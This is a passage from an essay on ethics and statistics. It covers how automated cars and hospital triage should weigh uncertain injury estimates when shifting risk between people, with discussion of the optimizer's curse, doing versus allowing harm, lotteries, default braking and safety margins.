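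It is more promising to check the two parts of expected harm separately. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 risk comes from a 1-in-500 chance of a collision and a 5% chance that the collision causes a serious injury. About 5,000 swerves should produce ten collisions, enough to notice if collisions were twice as likely as predicted. Noticing a doubling of the 5% injury rate takes about 200 collisions. The fleet would need 100,000 swerves to produce that many, but researchers can use crashes between human-driven cars instead. This assumes that people are hurt in the same way when an automated car swerves, and that assumption is less certain if the automated car's collisions happen at different speeds and angles.

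## When an estimation error changes who should bear the risk

Few manufacturers could wait for 100,000 emergency swerves before deciding how their cars should steer, so a car that shifts risk will act on estimates that nobody has fully checked. Some of those estimates will be wrong, but only some kinds of error change who should bear the risk.

Suppose a car can't stop in time. If it brakes and stays on course, one person, A, has a 30% risk of serious injury. If it swerves, A is safe but another person, B, has a 20% risk. Both figures include the chance of a collision. On these estimates, swerving leads to ten fewer serious injuries in every 100 such emergencies.

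### Three kinds of error

Now suppose the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that a typical error doubles or halves the odds. The estimated log-odds are −0.85 for A and −1.39 for B. About two times in three, A's true risk will lie between 18% and 46%, and B's between 11% and 33%.

If the two errors are independent, the gap between the log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or 0.99. The estimated gap is 0.54, so there is a 29% chance that B's true risk is the higher of the two. Even with that chance of error, swerving reduces injuries on average.

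| In 1,000 emergencies | Number | Effect of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| A really has the higher risk | 707 | About 129 fewer serious injuries |
| B really has the higher risk | 293 | About 33 more |
| Total | 1,000 | About 96 fewer |

Swerving prevents about 0.10 injuries per emergency, almost as many as it would if the estimates were exact. The car chooses the wrong person to bear the risk fairly often, but in those cases the two people's true risks tend to be closer together.

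Errors that affect both estimates alike are even less likely to change who should bear the risk. If the injury formula overstates everyone's odds by a factor of two, the true risks are about 18% for A and 11% for B, and swerving is still right. The chance that B's true risk is higher falls from 29% to 22% when half of the error variance is shared, and to 4% when 90% is shared.

But if the model underestimates the risk to people like B by half, their true risk is 40%, and each swerve adds 0.10 serious injuries on average instead of preventing 0.10. Over 1,000 emergencies, swerving would cause 100 extra serious injuries, and the error won't average out with more driving. Swerving becomes the worse choice once B's true risk is more than 1.5 times the estimate.

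The fourfold spread in pelvis strength among women of the same age is therefore a smaller problem for shifting risk than it seems, as long as the estimated average for those women is right. The Brain Injury Criterion is a bigger problem because its average estimates were far too high.

### The optimiser's curse

The calculation for A and B assumed that true risks scatter evenly around the estimates. That assumption often fails when a planner compares many options and picks the one with the lowest estimate, because an option can have the lowest estimate either because it is safe or because its risk was greatly underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated even when every estimate is right on average.

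*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which applies to risks as follows. Let P be the option the planner picks and S the option that is truly safest. P's true risk is at least as high as S's, because S is the safest. P's estimated risk is no higher than S's, because the planner picked P. True risk minus estimated risk is therefore at least as large for P as for S. For S, that difference is zero on average, so P's true risk is on average at least as high as its estimate.

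The effect grows with the number of options. The table assumes that every option has a true risk of 20% and that each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7, as before.

| Options compared | Average error in the lowest estimate | Typical lowest estimate, independent errors | Typical lowest estimate, 90% of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations too low | 14% | 18% |
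| 3 | 0.85 | 12% | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4% | 13% |

The last column probably represents real planners better, because neighbouring paths rely on the same forecasts and the same injury formula. Even in that column, a planner with 100 paths would typically report a 13% risk for a path whose true risk is 20%.

This matters for shifting risk because a car has one way to brake in a straight line and many ways to swerve. If a planner compares braking with 99 swerves and all 100 options are equally dangerous, a swerve will have the lowest estimate 99 times in 100. The planner will then move danger onto someone else for no benefit, even though it estimates a large one. The Tsinghua researchers suspected the same effect in their planner, which chose among 25 actions.

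The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported before they corrected an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the originally reported 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

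Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose people in such emergencies have a 25% risk on average, and the new estimates get half the weight. Averaging in log-odds moves A's estimate from 30% to 27% and B's from 20% to 22%. A's estimated risk is still higher, but the expected gain from swerving falls by half.

The order of the two risks can change if one estimate is much less reliable than the other. Suppose A's 30% is well established, but B's 20% comes from so little data that it should get only a fifth of the weight, with the rest going to the 35% average risk for B's kind of collision. B's corrected estimate is then about 32%, which is higher than A's, so the car should stay on course.

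Ben-Haim objects that the prior probabilities need a source. Crash records can supply them for common collisions. For a new type of scooter, an engineer would have to decide which older vehicle it resembles, and the correction would be only as good as that judgement.

### The case for acting on estimates

People who want cars to minimise expected harm point out that refusing to choose also distributes risk, because a car that ignores its estimates and stays on course leaves the danger with A. In the 1,000 emergencies with independent errors, about 317 people are seriously injured if the car always stays on course, about 269 if it tosses a coin, and about 221 if it follows the rough estimates. A coarse estimate is better than none if it is calibrated for the people involved.

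Krügel and Uhl studied how people would distribute risk in ordinary driving by asking 1,807 people in Germany to place a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants knew that the middle position made a collision least likely and that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, they moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps on a 99-step scale for each extra passenger. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk.

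The survey shows that many people accept some shifting of risk to reduce deaths. It doesn't show whether they would accept this if the estimates were unreliable, because the researchers told participants how the collision risk changed with distance. Other surveys suggest that many people would reject such shifting. Hölzer examined data from a study by Bigman and Gray in which people could choose to treat two groups equally. By his reading, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save the larger group, the reverse of what Paulo and Kirchmair's book reports.

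Sometimes one option is so much more dangerous than the other that no plausible estimation error would change the decision. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey imagines a self-driving car that meets a bus in its lane on a cliffside road. If the car continues, the bus will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% risk of death, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. Even if hitting the wall were certain to kill the occupant, this choice would lead to at most 1.3 expected deaths.

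The first owners of self-driving cars will probably be wealthier than average, so cars that always protected their occupants would shift risk onto poorer people in ordinary cars. Berkey therefore wants a fair distribution of risk as well as a low total.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Many people believe that causing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. Woollard illustrates this in *The New Trolley Problem* with Bob, who has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late. Most people think Bob may drive on in the second version but may not push the boulder in the first, although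 either choice would save Bob and leave Victor to be crushed.

Woollard argues that people's bodies could not really belong to them if others were free to harm them for a good enough purpose, or if they always had to use their bodies to rescue others. B could object on similar grounds to a car that swerves.

A simple way to include this view in the calculation is to count harm that the car causes by swerving as k times as bad as harm it allows by staying on course. The car should then swerve only if:

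k × 20% < 30%

A k above 1.5 rules out swerving. Someone who thinks causing an injury is twice as bad as allowing one would keep the car on course even if both estimates were perfect. Someone with a k of 1.2 would swerve on perfect estimates, but not if B's risk were really 26%, because 1.2 × 26% is more than 30%. Someone who gives even a little extra weight to causing harm therefore needs more accurate estimates than someone who gives it none. Some people would reject swerving into B at any ratio, so a single number can't represent everyone's view.

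#### Is the car a driver or a bystander?

A car that stays on course and hits A may have done more than allow the injury. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considered a similar question in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson distinguished the trolley's driver, who would kill the five by driving into them, from a bystander at a switch, who would only let them die. At the time, she thought it was permissible for either of them to turn the trolley.

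Thomson changed her mind in "Turning the Trolley" (2008). According to a summary from Oxford University Press, she gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill the bystander instead. Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, takes her argument to be that people who would not sacrifice themselves if they could are not permitted to kill the one to save the five.

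*Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that Thomson's later view is illuminating but mistaken. One difficulty is that people are often permitted to do things for others that they would not do at the cost of their own lives. A bystander's reluctance to die is understandable, but it isn't clear why it should determine what happens to the five.

A self-driving car is more like the driver than the bystander, because the car itself endangers both A and B. If hitting A also counts as causing harm, the multiplier applies to both sides and cancels out, so the choice depends on the estimates again. A hospital that takes a ventilator from one patient to save another is more like the bystander, because it didn't cause the second patient's illness.

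Woollard warns against applying either comparison directly to machines. Whether a car causes harm or allows it may depend on whether we regard the car as an agent, and on what manufacturers, owners and other road users expect. If everyone expected cars to brake in their lane, for example, people on the pavement would have a stronger complaint against a car that swerved into them. Society may have to negotiate new distinctions for driverless cars instead of working out how the old ones apply.

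### Responsibility for the danger

Unlike the victims in Thomson's trolley cases, who are all innocent, people in traffic sometimes create the danger themselves. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines three students who race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The truck can hit them or swerve onto a footpath and hit a man walking back from lunch. Kauppinen argues that the driver should not swerve, even though it would save three people and endanger only one, because the students' recklessness forced the choice.

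In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road that they reasonably believe is closed to traffic. Much as in the first case, they jump over a barrier in front of a car. Since they couldn't have known about the danger, Kauppinen thinks the car should minimise harm by swerving towards the one pedestrian.

On this view, people are liable to bear a risk if they voluntarily did something they could have known might create it, and could have avoided doing so without giving up too much. The user of a well-maintained self-driving car is therefore liable, but only to a low degree. If the car malfunctions and must endanger either its user or someone sunbathing in a park, Kauppinen suggests that it could choose at random, with a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather.

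Hölzer reports that 53.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to spare people who had obeyed the rules, even when they could choose to treat everyone equally.

Injury estimates can matter less when one person is responsible for the danger. If A ran into the road recklessly and B is on the pavement, a model that underestimates B's risk by half does no harm, because the car should stay on course anyway. But the car would have to determine why A is in the road, and people there for different reasons could look almost the same on camera. Kauppinen accepts that cars can't make such judgements and suggests that humans might drive where collisions with people are likely, even though this would probably cause more accidents. That is a serious drawback when the benefit is fairer treatment in cases that Kauppinen concedes may be rare. Giving more of the risk to the car's own user is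 more practical, because the car can always identify its user.

### Lotteries between near-equal claims

When two people have almost equally strong claims to protection, a lottery gives each a chance of receiving it. Thomson mentions the philosopher John Taurek, who doubted that numbers alone should decide whom to save and might have told the trolley driver to flip a coin.

Other theories always protect the person with the stronger claim. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and that the car should act on the strongest claim. A person's claim is stronger the worse their injury would be. If two people's estimated risks were 21% and 20%, such a car would always endanger the second person, even though the estimates aren't accurate enough to show reliably whose risk is higher.

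If the estimates are right, a lottery adds few injuries in such cases. Tossing a coin between risks of 21% and 20% adds half an injury per 100 emergencies compared with choosing the lower risk, while tossing one between A and B adds five. But a lottery also limits the harm if the model is wrong about a whole group, as the table shows.

| Policy | Injuries per 100 emergencies if B's risk is 20% | If B's risk is really 40% |
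|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 20 | 40 |
| Always stay on course | 30 | 30 |
| Toss a coin | 25 | 35 |

Flipping a coin leads to at most five more injuries than the better policy, while each of the other policies can lead to ten more. If the manufacturer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it expects 30 injuries under any of the three policies. Flipping a coin then adds no expected injuries, and it keeps the danger from always falling on people like A or always on people like B.

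People who think causing harm is worse than allowing it will still object to tossing a coin, because the car would swerve into B half the time without a clear benefit. They would break the tie by staying on course. Lotteries are easier to defend when no option is the default, as when two patients arrive together and need the same unused ventilator.

### Braking by default

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues in an article he wrote as a doctoral candidate that a car facing a crash should brake rather than swerve. He argues that swerving is justified only if the car can predict the result well enough, and that it adds uncertainties the car can't control. Other road users may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit something it hadn't detected.

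UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, allows a car to swerve if the swerve meets three conditions. It must be at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and everyone else. It must not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path. And it must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The first condition contains no safety margin, so a car could meet it with a tiny estimated advantage. The second is stricter, because it forbids swerving to avoid one road user if the car is predicted to hit another instead.

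*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) gives a physical reason to brake rather than turn. Tyres have limited grip, and turning uses some of the grip that braking needs. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is ten metres from a pedestrian, and its tyres can produce a total acceleration of 8 m/s². If the car uses all of this for braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it uses 6 m/s² for turning, only 5.3 m/s² is left for braking (√(8² − 6²)), and after ten metres the car is still travelling at about 34 km/h.

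For an average adult and a car with a front 75 cm high, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about an 8% risk of serious or fatal injury at 21 km/h and 18% at 34 km/h. If the car would hit the first pedestrian at 21 km/h but a second at 34 km/h, swerving towards the second reduces expected harm only if the car is less than half as likely to hit them. This calculation doesn't include the risk of losing control, which Davnall considers the main danger of swerving.

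The argument applies only to emergencies, and Davnall restricts it to those in which the car could not hit another vehicle. Krügel and Uhl reject braking as a general answer because a car has to choose a position between a cyclist and oncoming traffic long before any crash is imminent. A car can often wait behind the cyclist, but it can't wait behind every cyclist forever.

### Requiring a margin

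A manufacturer could also let the car shift risk only when the estimated benefit exceeds the estimated harm by a set factor. It could set that factor by requiring 95% confidence that B's true risk is lower than A's. With independent errors of 0.7 in log-odds and a 20% estimate for B, the car could then shift risk from A to B only if its estimate for A were at least 56%. That is too strict, because it would block the original swerve from A to B, which prevents nearly 100 injuries in 1,000 emergencies if the errors are random.

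It makes more sense to base the margin on errors that could affect a whole group. If the model might underestimate the risk to people like B by half, the car should swerve only when A's risk is more than twice B's estimated risk, or above 40%. For someone who also considers causing harm 1.5 times as bad as allowing it, the threshold rises to three times B's estimated risk, or 60%.

Ben-Haim proposes a margin that depends on how reliable each estimate is. The decision-maker first sets the worst acceptable result, then asks how wrong each estimate could be before the result became unacceptable:

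robustness = (highest acceptable risk − estimated risk) / typical error

Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 40%, and the typical error is 5 percentage points for A and 15 for B. Staying on course has a robustness of 2 (10 / 5), and swerving has a robustness of 1.3 (20 / 15), so the car stays on course. If the limit were 32%, robustness would be 0.4 for staying on course and 0.8 for swerving, so the car would swerve. The method needs no prior probabilities, but who is endangered can depend on the chosen limit.

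Any margin favours the people who would be safe if the car did nothing. A pays for this whenever the estimates are right.

### Broad classes and unfamiliar cases

Cars could shift risk only between broad classes, such as from cyclists and pedestrians to people inside cars. Evans and colleagues note that the German ethics commission's rule seems to allow only categories of this kind. But the type of road user is a poor guide when both people are pedestrians or when the car is choosing between two separate collisions.

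Another rule is not to shift risk when the people or conditions differ from those in the data behind the estimate. Monfort and Mueller's formula excludes children under 16, so a car shouldn't use it to compare a child's risk with an adult's. Disagreement between several neural networks can help a car detect some unfamiliar conditions.

When a car abstains from shifting risk, the danger stays with whoever already faced it. Children, wheelchair users and riders of unusual vehicles appear rarely in crash data, so a car that abstained whenever it met them might protect them less than it protects other people. Developers would have to add a separate precaution, such as making the car drive more slowly near them.

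### The rules applied to the earlier cases

The ratio in the table below is the estimated harm a shift prevents divided by the estimated harm it causes. If the shift looks worthwhile, the ratio is also how many times larger than estimated the harm to the newly endangered person could be before the choice reversed. The margin rule requires a ratio above 2. For hospitals, the equivalent of braking is leaving a treatment with the patient who has it.

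| Case | Ratio | Brake or leave things as they are | Margin above 2 | Broad classes only | Abstain outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving from A to B | 1.5 | Brake | Brake | Swerve only if B's class is safer | Swerve |
| More room for a cyclist, less for an oncoming car | 2.0 | Wait behind the cyclist | Don't move over | Move over | Move over, except near the retirement village |
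| Moving from a cyclist towards a lorry | 3.0 | Brake in lane | Move | Move | Move if the forecasts suit the conditions |
| Steering towards a man of 20 instead of a man of 80 | 2.8 (1.3 at the low end of the age effect) | Brake | Steer towards the younger man | Ignore age | Steer towards the younger man |
| Two cars at night, turning one to spare its driver | 7 to 8 | Brake without turning | Brake and turn | Brake without turning | Brake and turn |
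| The girl in Santa Monica | Unknown | Brake | Brake | Possibly swerve towards the queue | Brake |
| Moving ventilators under New York's plan | 0.7 in the simulation | Leave them | Leave them | Move them by priority band | Leave them if organ scores are missing |
| Offering a liver to a man of 65 instead of a woman of 30 | 1.6 over five years, 0.5 over a lifetime | No default | Treat as a tie | Ignore age | Offer it to the man |

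Braking is acceptable in all the emergencies, but it gives up a large benefit in the night-time crash. A margin of 2 keeps that benefit, but it also allows the move towards the lorry, which turned out to be a mistake because of two separate twofold errors. A margin of 2 is therefore too small when the collision forecast and the injury estimate could each be wrong by a factor of two. Requiring a ratio above 4 would block that move and still allow the turn.

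Broad classes do worst when they are poorly calibrated. In the simulation, moving ventilators between New York's broad priority bands would have caused more deaths. In Santa Monica, a rule that always favoured pedestrians over people in cars might have sent the Waymo towards the queue, although braking left the girl with only minor injuries.

None of the rules fixes the liver score's five-year limit. The margin rule treats the choice as a tie only because the man's five-year advantage is small, though a tie is still better for the woman than losing. If the ratio had been 3 over five years and still 0.5 over a lifetime, the man would have gotten the liver. Abstaining doesn't help either, because hospitals have plenty of five-year survival records for patients like both of them.
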